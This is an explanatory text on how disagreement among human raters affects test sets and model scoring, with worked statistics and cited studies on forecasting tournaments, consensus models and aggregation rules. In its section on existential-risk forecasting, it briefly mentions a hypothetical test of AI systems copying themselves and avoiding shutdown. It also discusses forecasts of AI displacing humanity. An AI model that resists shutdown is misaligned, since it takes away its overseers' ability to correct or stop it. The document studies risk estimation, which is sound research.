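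The objection is that if neither rater is mistaken, they seem to have nothing left to disagree about. If "the cyclist is riskier than the car park" just means "riskier by my weights", both raters are telling the truth, but they no longer contradict each other, just as one person who says "I'm hungry" doesn't contradict another who says "I'm not". If the sentence instead means the same thing for both raters, anyone who accepts it seems bound to think that whoever denies it is wrong, and the disagreement isn't faultless.

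Kölbel's solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. The two raters judge the same claim, but it is true from one perspective and false from the other, and a person is at fault only for believing something untrue from their own. The raters can therefore contradict each other without either being at fault. It's doubtful that they still really disagree, though, because it's unclear why R6 should care that R1 believes something true from R1's perspective.

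Raters who agree on all the facts can still want incompatible things to happen. For example, one may want an automated car to slow down for a cyclist while another wants it to keep its speed. This gives them plenty to argue about, even if no fact makes one of them right. Disagreements about taste are harder to explain, because two diners who disagree about rhubarb can order different desserts.

Two raters can disagree without either being at fault, but some ratings are still faulty. A rater may have missed a cyclist in the scenario, clicked at random, or applied weights that they would reject after a moment's thought. Some values can also be criticised by people who don't share them. A rater who gives no weight to injuries outside the car has made no factual error, but few people would call their ratings faultless.

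### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some splits that survive a long discussion don't seem to be about values. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, appears to be an example. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. They estimated, among other things, the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. Whether that happens doesn't depend on how bad people think it would be.

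According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, even though the organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations and comments that teammates found most useful.

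The groups differed most over artificial intelligence, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, held a follow-up project in April and May 2023. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. The table gives the medians from both projects. The tournament figures come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director.

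| Chance by 2100 | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (tournament) | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (follow-up) | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Concerned | 25% | 20% |

In the tournament, the gap fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but measured as a ratio it fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence, since the forecasts weren't independent and news during the tournament may have reassured the specialists.

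Neither group behaved as the equal-weight view recommends for equals. The midpoint of their opening medians was 3.25 per cent. The specialists finished close to it, but the superforecasters moved further away. The two groups may not have regarded each other as equals. Karger recalls that when specialists cited a philosopher's book on existential risk, superforecasters replied that it was one person's opinion and not evidence. Each group had some claim to know better, the specialists because they understood the technology and the superforecasters because of their forecasting record.

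Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be.

The follow-up suggests that the two sides started from different precedents, which could also explain the split. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Misunderstanding is a less likely cause, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent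 31.

Much of the dispute seems to be about timing. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. That question covered other disasters as well as extinction, so the closer figures don't mean that the original gap disappears with time.

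The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. By the participants' estimates, the answer should close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but they put the chance of a "yes" at only about 1 per cent.

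Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk a person expected. So the results don't show which group's forecasts for 2100 are more reliable.

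They do show both groups making the same mistakes. Across four tests of AI ability, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters only 9.7. Both were too optimistic about green technology, where the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Averaging those two figures gives $4.00, and the identity shows how little that helps:

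12.25 = 12.5 − 0.25

The groups were wrong in the same direction, so averaging across them removed almost none of the error. Averaging helped more across the whole tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the current trend.

The extinction estimates may share a much larger bias. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median probability of 2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which was between the estimates of the two groups in the tournament. After the researchers showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have tested them in the same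 way. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates.

Waiting until 2100 won't do much to settle the disagreement either, because the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and both groups thought survival very likely. The probability of survival was 99.62 per cent in the superforecasters' final median and 97 per cent in the specialists'. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, so survival would be almost no evidence for either forecast.

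At least one group's estimate must be badly off, unless two people can reasonably draw very different probabilities from the same evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. But a decision-maker may not need to know which group is wrong. Karger advises trying both groups' numbers to see whether the decision changes. A precaution that is worth its cost if the risk is 0.38 per cent is normally worth it at 3 per cent too, so the split matters only for precautions that are worthwhile at the higher figure but too expensive at the lower one.

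## What should the reference standard be when raters split?

A decision-maker can sometimes act without knowing which raters are right, but someone building a test set has to record an answer for every scenario. The six invented raters scored the cyclist passing the parked lorry 1, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 9. The builder could record that as a 5, as "unsafe", as "disputed" or as six separate numbers, and a car could pass against one version and fail against another. Asking the raters a better question may reduce the split, so it makes sense to try that before choosing a rule for combining the ratings.

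### Removing avoidable disagreement

The easiest remedy is to supply missing facts. If half the raters picture a driver in the lorry's cab and the other half picture an empty lorry, the builder can write a scenario for each. Similarly, doctors on a medical panel who disagree about how to treat "mild angina" may have different grades of chest pain in mind, so the moderator can split the case and ask them to rate both versions. The builder can also anchor the scale by showing raters example scenes scored 2 and 8, but then has to exclude those scenes from any measure of agreement, because raters may just repeat the scores they were shown.

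Training can do much more. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes how 15 linguists and language-technology experts learned to label memes about COVID-19 and US politics. After reading the guidelines, they labelled 200 memes as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless, and identified whom the harmful ones targeted. They then discussed their disagreements and labelled the same 200 again before labelling the full collection of about 7,100. The table gives Cohen's kappa at each stage.

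| Stage | COVID-19: harm | COVID-19: target | Politics: harm | Politics: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt (200 memes) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Same memes after discussion | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Full collection | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Memory could explain part of the jump in agreement on the 200 memes, since the raters had just discussed the answers. But agreement hardly dropped on the full collection, most of which they had never discussed, so they must have learned something that carried over to new memes.

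The raters may have learned a convention, though. The guidelines count damage to someone's public image as harm, so a meme that mocks Joe Biden during an election can be "partially harmful" even if it is neither hateful nor offensive. Another team could teach its raters that mocking a candidate is ordinary politics, and those raters might agree with one another just as well while giving the opposite labels. A high kappa after training shows that people can apply a rule consistently, which may be all a platform needs to enforce its own policy, but it isn't evidence that the rule is right.

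To test whether training makes raters more accurate, researchers need a standard independent of the training. For a factual question such as road risk, they could use crash records. If drivers in New Zealand learned to look for ditches and power poles, their ratings should match the roads' actual crash rates better than before. No such record exists for the harm in a meme, but researchers could train two groups separately on the same guidelines and compare their labels. If raters agreed within each group but not between the groups, each group's discussions would have created its own convention.

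A structured tool can also produce high agreement. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, Duits and Kempes (2023) studied a tool for judging how likely a person is to commit ideologically motivated violence. Assessors use written criteria to rate 34 indicators, such as an expressed intention to attack, as low, moderate or high. They then make an overall judgement, with no fixed formula for combining the indicators. After a two-day course, two researchers independently assessed the files of 30 people convicted of terrorist offences. The ICC for their overall judgements was 0.81 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91).

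One researcher also assessed a set of files twice, at least six months apart, and the ICC between the two sets of overall judgements was 0.83. This was about the same as the researcher's agreement with a colleague. The comparison is rough because there were so few files, but it suggests that much of the remaining disagreement was occasion noise, which more training in the criteria might not remove.

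The study does not show how much of the agreement came from the tool, because nobody assessed the same files without it. The design also made agreement easier. Duits and Kempes told the second researcher which source the first had relied on for each indicator, and both researchers scored an indicator as 0 if the file didn't mention it. In practice, two assessors might trust different documents or make different guesses about missing information. Duits and Kempes acknowledge that such tools are often less reliable in the field.

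Written criteria don't always work this well. In the dataset used in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), five paid online workers rated each Instagram comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, using a rubric with examples. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1 per cent of the 9,553 comments that at least three of them considered cyberbullying. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for all 106,618 comments but 0.09 for these 9,553. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the selection leaves out the many obviously harmless comments.

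Bisharat and colleagues argue that because the workers had a rubric, their remaining disagreement must come from the subjectivity of the task and not from vague instructions. That doesn't follow, because a rubric can have gaps, as the one for the psychiatrists who rated chatbots did. The workers may also have disagreed because they couldn't tell from the thread whether the people insulting each other were friends.

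Training raters is a mistake if the builder wants to know how ordinary people react. A carmaker that wants to predict what will frighten its passengers needs ratings from people like its passengers. Training them to rate like safety engineers would raise agreement by removing the reactions the carmaker wants to measure.

### Is there one answer key?

Combining ratings into a single answer makes most sense if the raters are all trying to match the same answers, with varying success. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a way to test this for anthropologists, who often don't know the correct answers to their questions or which informants know the subject best. Their method, cultural consensus theory, estimates both at once.

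The theory assumes that there is one answer key for the whole group, that people answer independently of one another, and that each person is about equally competent across all the questions. Two raters then agree only because both partly know the key. If *D* is a rater's competence, meaning the correlation between that rater's answers and the key, the correlation between raters *i* and *j* should be:

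*r*ᵢⱼ ≈ *D*ᵢ × *D*ⱼ

With three raters, this is enough to work out everyone's competence without seeing the key. Suppose raters 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, raters 1 and 3 at 0.63, and raters 2 and 3 at 0.56. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's competence, squared:

*D*₁² = (0.72 × 0.63) ÷ 0.56 = 0.81

Rater 1's competence is therefore 0.9, and the other two raters have competences of 0.8 and 0.7. The researcher can then estimate the key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent raters.

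With more raters there are many more correlations than competences, so the correlations may not fit the theory. The usual check is to calculate the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between all pairs of raters. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one shared pattern can account for, and the second measures how much the best additional pattern accounts for. A common rule of thumb is to accept a single answer key if the first is at least three times the second. All the competences should also be positive, since a negative value would mean a rater reliably gives the opposite of the correct answer.

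The six invented raters pass this check, although they shouldn't. Over the five scenes, ratings within each camp (R1 to R3, and R4 to R6) correlate at about 0.98, and ratings from different camps correlate at about 0.63. The first two eigenvalues are about 4.8 and 1.1, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. The raters pass because all six rate the empty road lowest and the child highest. Without those two scenes, every correlation between the camps is negative, so a single key would give one camp negative competence. Five scenes are far too few for a proper test, and the usual advice is at least 20 questions. A builder should therefore repeat the check on the disputed scenarios alone, because agreement on the easy ones can hide a second answer key.

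Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose a more direct test that measures how well the estimated key and competences predict each person's answers. For the invented raters, one key would predict the ratings of the child very well and the ratings of the cyclist badly, which is more useful to know than a single ratio.

According to *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013), the model's competence estimates can differ substantially even when all raters are equally competent, so weighting raters by these estimates may reward luck. The article offers a statistical test for whether the differences are real.

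Passing every test would show only that the raters share an answer, which could still be wrong. If all the drivers overlooked ditches, their shared answer key would mark ditches as safe, and the most "competent" driver would be the one who overlooked them most consistently. If the check fails, the builder can use one of the later versions of the theory that allow several keys and sort the raters into groups, or can keep the whole distribution of answers.

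### Nine ratings under eight rules

Suppose nine raters score the risk in a scene from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 is low and 7 to 9 is high. Their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9.

| Rule | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.9 |
| Median | 7 |
| Majority label | High (6 of 9) |
| Worst case | 9 |
| Dawid–Skene weighting | High or low, depending on the raters' records |
| Discussion to consensus | Whatever the group settles on |
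| RAND/UCLA | Uncertain |
| Label distribution | 33% low, 0% middle, 67% high |

The mean uses the size of every rating, and averaging cancels some of the raters' independent errors. But here it falls in the middle band, which no rater chose. The median is less sensitive to a stray answer, and would not change if the person who gave a 1 had meant to give a 3. But it is less stable than the mean when a group is divided. If two raters changed their answers from 7 to 3, the mean would fall from 5.9 to 5.0, while the median would fall from 7 to 3.

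Averages can also hide the ratings that matter most. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored AI models' medical answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically significant problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.92 and a medical version of Llama 3.3 averaged 0.93, but 7.2 per cent of Gemini's ratings were negative, compared with 14.8 per cent of Llama's. The clinicians didn't judge the two models on the same set of cases, so we can't tell from these figures which is safer. Even so, the nearly identical averages hide a twofold difference in the share of negative ratings, which is a good reason to report that share alongside any mean.

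A majority label is easy to explain and act on, but a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote produce the same label. Bisharat and colleagues report their five raters' votes for each of the 9,553 comments that had a single most common severity level.

| Votes for the severity levels | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 4.1% |
| Four to one | 21.6% |
| Three to two | 28.6% |
| Three, one and one | 25.3% |
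| No level has more than two votes | 20.4% |

Bisharat and colleagues left another 1,757 cyberbullying comments out of this set because they had no single most common severity level. With those included, about a third of all the cyberbullying comments had no level chosen by at least three of the five raters. A majority rule can't label these comments, and a rule that takes the most common label would record some of them as "mild" because two of the five raters chose that level.

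The worst-case rule uses the highest rating, or labels a scenario dangerous if any rater does. This preserves a hazard that only one rater noticed, but it makes the standard stricter as the panel grows. If each rater wrongly flags a safe scenario 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a panel of nine will flag 37 per cent of safe scenarios, and a panel of 30 will flag 79 per cent. Requiring a fixed share of raters, such as a third, to flag a scenario largely avoids this problem.

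Dawid–Skene weighting, proposed in 1979, rests on the same idea as cultural consensus theory but records each kind of mistake a rater makes separately. It usually starts by treating the majority label for each scenario as correct. It then counts how often each rater says "low" when the provisional answer is "high", and the reverse. Next, it recalculates every scenario's answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing.

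Such weights can overturn a clear majority. Say the three people who gave low ratings turn out to be right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of scene, while the other six are right 65 per cent of the time. If high and low risk were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "low" are:

(0.95 ÷ 0.05)³ ÷ (0.65 ÷ 0.35)⁶ = 6,859 ÷ 41 ≈ 167

So the method would give a probability of more than 99 per cent that the scene is low risk, even though only six of the nine raters said so. That is sensible if the raters differ in skill and make independent mistakes, but the method can do harm if they differ in outlook. Suppose six motorists and three cyclists rate scenes with bicycles in them, and the cyclists see dangers that the motorists don't. The method starts from the majority's labels, so it treats the cyclists' extra warnings as false alarms and gives their votes less weight. It also requires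 a record of who gave which rating across many scenarios, which the cyberbullying dataset, like many others, lacks.

Discussion works best when somebody has missed a fact. When two of the three biopsy experts missed the tiny spot of invasive cancer, averaging the three readings would have been less useful than having the third expert point it out. But people may give way to the most senior or most stubborn person, so the builder should keep everyone's first ratings. For the full meme collection, Pramanick and colleagues took a majority vote instead of holding another discussion. If three raters chose three different labels, an additional person helped decide, so one more opinion could settle the hardest cases.

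The RAND/UCLA method combines discussion with a formal rule. Medical researchers use it to decide whether a treatment is appropriate for a given kind of patient. Panellists rate each case from 1 to 9 on their own, meet to discuss the results, and rate again. The moderator does not push them to agree. According to *The Post-thrombotic Syndrome-Prevention and Treatment*, a treatment is appropriate if the median is 7 to 9 without disagreement, inappropriate if the median is 1 to 3 without disagreement, and uncertain otherwise. For panels of eight to ten people, disagreement means that at least three ratings fall in 1 to 3 and at least three in 7 to 9. If we apply this rule to risk, the scene is "uncertain" because three of the nine ratings are low and six are high, even though the median is high.

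This result depends on one point in one rating. If the rater who gave a 3 had given a 4, only two ratings would be low, the panel would no longer meet the definition of disagreement, and the scene would be "high". It would still be uncertain under the stricter version in *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, which requires agreement rather than just the absence of disagreement. For a panel of this size, agreement means that no more than two ratings fall outside the band containing the median, and here three would. That study had a panel of 14, including patients' representatives, researchers and ethicists, rate recommendations about informed consent. After the first round, 34 were appropriate, 19 uncertain and none inappropriate.

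*SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes another version, in which a panel disagrees if at least one rater gives a 1 and at least one gives a 9, with the option of discarding the most extreme ratings first. The nine raters disagree under that definition, but not if the 1 and the 9 are discarded. A builder who uses any of these rules should choose the version before seeing the ratings.

"Uncertain" also covers very different panels. Nine people who all give a 5 get the same label as nine who split between 2 and 8. The label is more useful with a note on whether the ratings were clustered in the middle, scattered, or split into two groups.

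A label distribution keeps the share of raters behind each answer, so there is no need to choose one answer. Bisharat and colleagues found that AI models can learn to predict such distributions with little extra work. They adjusted the output probabilities of a model after training it on majority labels, which achieved most of the improvement they got from retraining a model on the full distributions.

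A distribution is also imprecise when there are few raters. With five, a recorded share of 60 per cent has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so a 3–2 vote may well have been 2–3 with other raters. Nor does a distribution record who gave which answer. In a dataset about irony, a model that predicted distributions matched both men's and women's judgements better than a model trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a single distribution can't give men's and women's judgements of the same comment different weights. It is safest to keep the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater, because researchers can calculate a mean, a majority or a distribution from them later but can't recover them from a mean.

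### Shortcuts that create a consensus

A published reference standard may look more settled than the ratings behind it. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) assessed 3,000 videos that YouTube, TikTok and Instagram showed to accounts registered to 13- and 18-year-olds. When one rater rated a video's harm low and another rated it high, the team recorded "medium". In one comedy sketch with inflammatory language, one rater saw a parody and another could not tell it from real hate speech. Neither rater thought the sketch was moderately harmful, but the team gave it the same label as videos that raters may have agreed were moderate.

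The checking was also one-sided, because a second rater looked only at the videos that the first had called harmful. If 100 videos in 1,000 are harmful and the first rater misses 20, the second rater never sees those 20 but can still remove false alarms. This pushes the study's estimates down, including its finding that 15 per cent of the videos YouTube recommended to the younger accounts during passive scrolling were harmful. Having a second rater check a random sample of the "safe" videos would have shown how large the effect was.

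Deleting ambiguous scenarios has a stronger effect. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* (Wu, Sun and Gu, 2021) started with 300 clips. Two experts deleted those that were too complicated, showed a vague danger or more than one danger, or could easily confuse a driver, which left 42. Seven more were dropped because two other experts didn't agree well enough on when to stop the clip. Statistical checks on drivers' answers then reduced the remaining 35 to 20.

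This is reasonable for an exam, because drivers shouldn't lose marks on a question without a clear answer. But the same 20 clips would be poor evidence that people agree about hazards, or that a car can cope with ordinary traffic, where a van and a pedestrian may both be about to move. Deleting the three middle scenes from the invented table would raise agreement on safe/unsafe labels from 65 to 100 per cent, even though the raters' judgements would be the same.

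Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out the middle ground between safe and unsafe instructions in *GuardianBench*. In their test, an AI model sees a picture of a room and an instruction for a household robot, and judges whether carrying out the instruction would be safe. Every picture comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction. For example, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill next to the curtains is not. Trained experts scored each hazardous instruction from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood. Lu and colleagues discarded any instruction whose two scores multiplied to less than 9, rather than labelling it safe. The safe instructions got no risk scores.

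In a subset that raters labelled again independently, kappa for the safe/unsafe label was 0.83. High agreement is expected when the set has no borderline hazards. The threshold also removes more than mild hazards. Of the 25 possible combinations of severity and likelihood, 14 fall below 9, including the greatest severity with the lowest likelihood (5 × 1 = 5). The cyclist and the lorry door fit that profile, and scenes like it are among the most likely to divide raters. The benchmark can still serve its main purpose, which is to test whether a model changes its answer when the instruction changes, but a good score is weak evidence of how a robot would handle rare catastrophes.

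Removing ratings can have the same effect as removing scenarios. He and colleagues kept a person's ratings of a motorway event only if they correlated at 0.3 or more with the group's averages. Suppose the averages for five clips are 1, 2, 7, 4 and 2, because most people are frightened when the car ahead brakes in the third clip. Someone who finds a lane change in the second clip more alarming might answer 1, 7, 3, 2 and 2. Those ratings have a correlation of 0 with the averages, so the rule would remove them even if the person had paid full attention.

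The rule isn't very good at catching careless people either. With only five clips, roughly three in ten sets of random answers would correlate with the average at 0.3 or more. Researchers could identify people who aren't watching by including a few clips with an obvious answer, or by showing some clips twice, without treating disagreement as carelessness. If they do screen by agreement, they can publish the results with and without the excluded ratings.

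### How many raters?

The standard error of a mean rating is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. Turning this round gives the number of raters needed:

*n* = (standard deviation ÷ target standard error)²

To estimate the mean rating with a standard error of half a point, we need about 30 raters for the pedestrian at the kerb, where the standard deviation is 2.74, and 55 for the cyclist, where it is 3.69. Two are enough for the child running into the road. Using the same number of raters for every scenario therefore wastes money on the easy ones and leaves the means for the disputed ones too imprecise. The nine ratings used above have a standard deviation of 3.0, so their mean of 5.9 has a standard error of one point.

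To describe a split, the builder needs to estimate the share of raters in each camp, because even a precise average doesn't show how raters divide. This takes more raters than estimating the average. If opinion is evenly divided, estimating the shares with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 100 raters, and a standard error of 10 points requires 25.

Small panels often miss a minority view. If one driver in ten would see a serious danger in a scene, a panel of five has a 59 per cent chance of including none of those drivers. A panel needs 22 raters to have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one.

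A practical compromise is to start with five to ten raters per scenario and add more where they disagree. The builder should also add raters to a random sample of the scenarios on which the first few agreed, to find out how often they missed a disagreement. If 20 per cent of people disagree with the majority about a scenario, the first five raters will all give the majority view about a third of the time.

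### Missed dangers and false alarms

Any rule that ends in "safe" or "unsafe" also has to take into account what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a scenario is really dangerous, *M* the cost of missing a danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Calling the scenario safe has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and calling it unsafe has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. "Unsafe" is the cheaper answer if:

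*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and at 99 times as bad it falls to 1 per cent. A majority vote does not adjust for how bad each mistake is. It can be far too lenient for a filter whose false alarms take a moderator one minute each to check, and too strict for a system that deletes people's posts automatically.

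However, the share of raters who say "dangerous" is not the same as *p*. A third of raters might call a type of scene dangerous when records show that 4 in 100 such scenes lead to a collision or a near miss. The right label would then be "safe" at a cost ratio of 9 to 1 and "unsafe" at 99 to 1. Without outcome records, the builder has to guess how votes translate into probabilities, and should say so. If the question is whether people find something acceptable, there may be no separate fact for *p* to refer to. In that case, the share of raters is the answer, and the builder has to decide how large a minority should be able to block something.

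The best rule therefore depends on what the reference standard is for.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often something causes harm | Mean or median of independent estimates, checked against outcomes | All the raters share a bias |
| Apply a written policy | Majority of trained raters, with the vote recorded | The policy itself is wrong |
| Find possible dangers for a second check | Flag a scenario if a fixed share of raters see danger | Too many false alarms |
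| Give advice where "undecided" is an acceptable answer | RAND/UCLA | One rating changes the class |
| Combine raters of unequal skill on a factual question | Dawid–Skene | The method treats a different outlook as error |
| Predict how people will react | Label distribution from untrained raters | Too few raters to estimate the shares |

A carmaker may need two of these standards for the same clip. To predict how passengers will feel as the car passes the lorry, it needs the whole distribution of ratings, because a car designed for a passenger who feels a 5 would suit neither group. To decide whether the car should slow down, it needs an estimate of how often the door opens, and has to weigh a possible death against a few seconds' delay, while also taking the passengers' fear into account.

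## How should a model be scored against raters who disagree?

A model that matches human labels on 88 per cent of traffic scenes seems to get about one scene in eight wrong. But suppose that raters are unanimous about 80 per cent of the scenes and split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on the other 20 per cent. Whatever the model answers on a split scene, half the raters disagree with it. Even the best possible model would match a randomly chosen rater only 90 per cent of the time:

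(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90

The noise ceiling is the best score that any predictor can reach against raters who disagree. If a share *p* of raters call a scene unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" matches a randomly chosen rater with probability *p*, and a model that answers "safe" matches one with probability 1 − *p*. Switching between the two answers gives a weighted average of these probabilities, which can't exceed the larger one. So the ceiling for a scene is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the ceiling for a test set is the average over its scenes.

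The model at 88 per cent is therefore only two points below the limit. Every answer scores the same on an evenly split scene, so the model must have lost those two points on the unanimous ones. It gets one in 40 of the unanimous scenes wrong, which matters because one of those errors could involve a child running into the road.

Majority labels can hide disagreement between raters. A panel of five can't tie, so every split scene gets a label, and anyone who sees only the labels will assume a good model should score 100 per cent. By contrast, if 70 per cent of people would call a scene unsafe, a large panel will almost always label it "unsafe", and a model can match that label every time even though three people in ten disagree with it.

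Small panels also make the ceiling look too high. If opinion on a scene is evenly divided, the true ceiling is 50 per cent, but the larger side in a panel of five will have 69 per cent of the votes on average, because chance produces some lopsided panels.

### Correlation with average ratings

For numerical ratings, a model's correlation with the average ratings can be at most the square root of the averages' reliability. The average ratings for the 210 dashcam photographs have a reliability of 0.98, so the maximum correlation is 0.99.

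In 2024, Driessen and colleagues asked GPT-4V 24 questions about each photograph, on topics such as stress, comfort and danger, and combined the answers into one score, which had a correlation of 0.78 with those averages. The correlation rose to 0.83 in a regression that added the number of people in the picture, the size of the objects and the speed of the car, which neither GPT-4V nor the human raters knew.

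GPT-4V's correlation of 0.78 is far higher than a typical person's 0.41. But its score for each photograph combined about 440 answers, so it is fairer to compare it with the average of several people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of eight to ten people would do about as well. GPT-4V also needed other photographs for comparison. When it saw one at a time, it rated the risk at 20 out of 100 in 74 per cent of cases, and the correlation fell to 0.38.

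Correlations can't detect a model that rates everything too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) had five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The models consistently gave lower ratings than 50 human professionals. Pinto and colleagues call this underestimation, which assumes that the professionals were right. Even if they weren't, anyone who uses a fixed cut-off needs to know about the gap.

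### Comparing the model with a held-out human

Another way to judge a model's score is to ask what a person would get. Take one rater out of the panel and calculate two numbers for each scene:

held-out rater's score = share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as that rater

model's score = share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the model

Then average both over all the scenes, and repeat with each rater held out in turn.

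Suppose a model labels the empty road and the dense traffic safe and the other three invented scenes unsafe. With R3 held out, R3 scores 60 per cent and the model scores 80. Over all six raters, the average person scores 65 per cent and the model scores 73, which is the noise ceiling for these scenes. The model beats the typical rater by never choosing the less common answer, whereas people lose points whenever they hold a minority view. It can therefore be easy for a model to score better than a human when raters disagree.

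The score also doesn't show which raters the model agreed with. This model agreed with R4, R5 and R6 about both the pedestrian and the cyclist, but it would have scored the same if it had agreed with the other three.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test, and found that AI raters could sometimes replace human ones. But their test requires the same people to rate every scenario, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this requirement by comparing panels. They repeatedly draw three human ratings for each scenario, replace one with the AI rater's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The AI rater passes if this sum is above zero by more than sampling error could explain:

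(mixed alpha − human alpha) + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The second term is the allowed loss, equal to a 10 per cent rise in disagreement. For example, if human alpha is 0.20, mixed alpha must be clearly above 0.12.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 per cent). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95 (47 per cent), though some of the extra passes may be luck, since each model had several attempts. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one dataset and none passing on four others.

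One image dataset also had independent correct answers, so the test results could be compared with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### Scoring against the whole distribution

If the reference standard keeps the label distribution, a model can predict the share of raters behind each answer. Cross-entropy measures how well it does. If *p* is the share of raters who say "unsafe" and *q* is the share that the model predicts:

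cross-entropy = −[*p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*)]

Cross-entropy compares a model's predicted share for each answer, *q*, with the actual share of raters who gave it, *p*. Lower scores are better. The minimum, reached when *q* equals *p*, is the entropy of the raters' own answers. The amount above that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. A simpler measure is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares.

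The table shows three invented models judging a scene that 70 per cent of raters call unsafe.

| Predicted share who say "unsafe" | Matches the majority label? | Total variation | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| 70% | Yes | 0 | 0.88 |
| 45% | No | 0.50 | 1.07 |

Scoring against majority labels gives the first two models the same score and counts the third as wrong, although the third model's prediction is closer to the raters' answers than the first's. Cross-entropy penalises misplaced certainty especially heavily. A model that predicts 0 per cent for an answer that even one rater gave gets an infinite penalty, so researchers usually keep predictions slightly away from 0 and 100 per cent.

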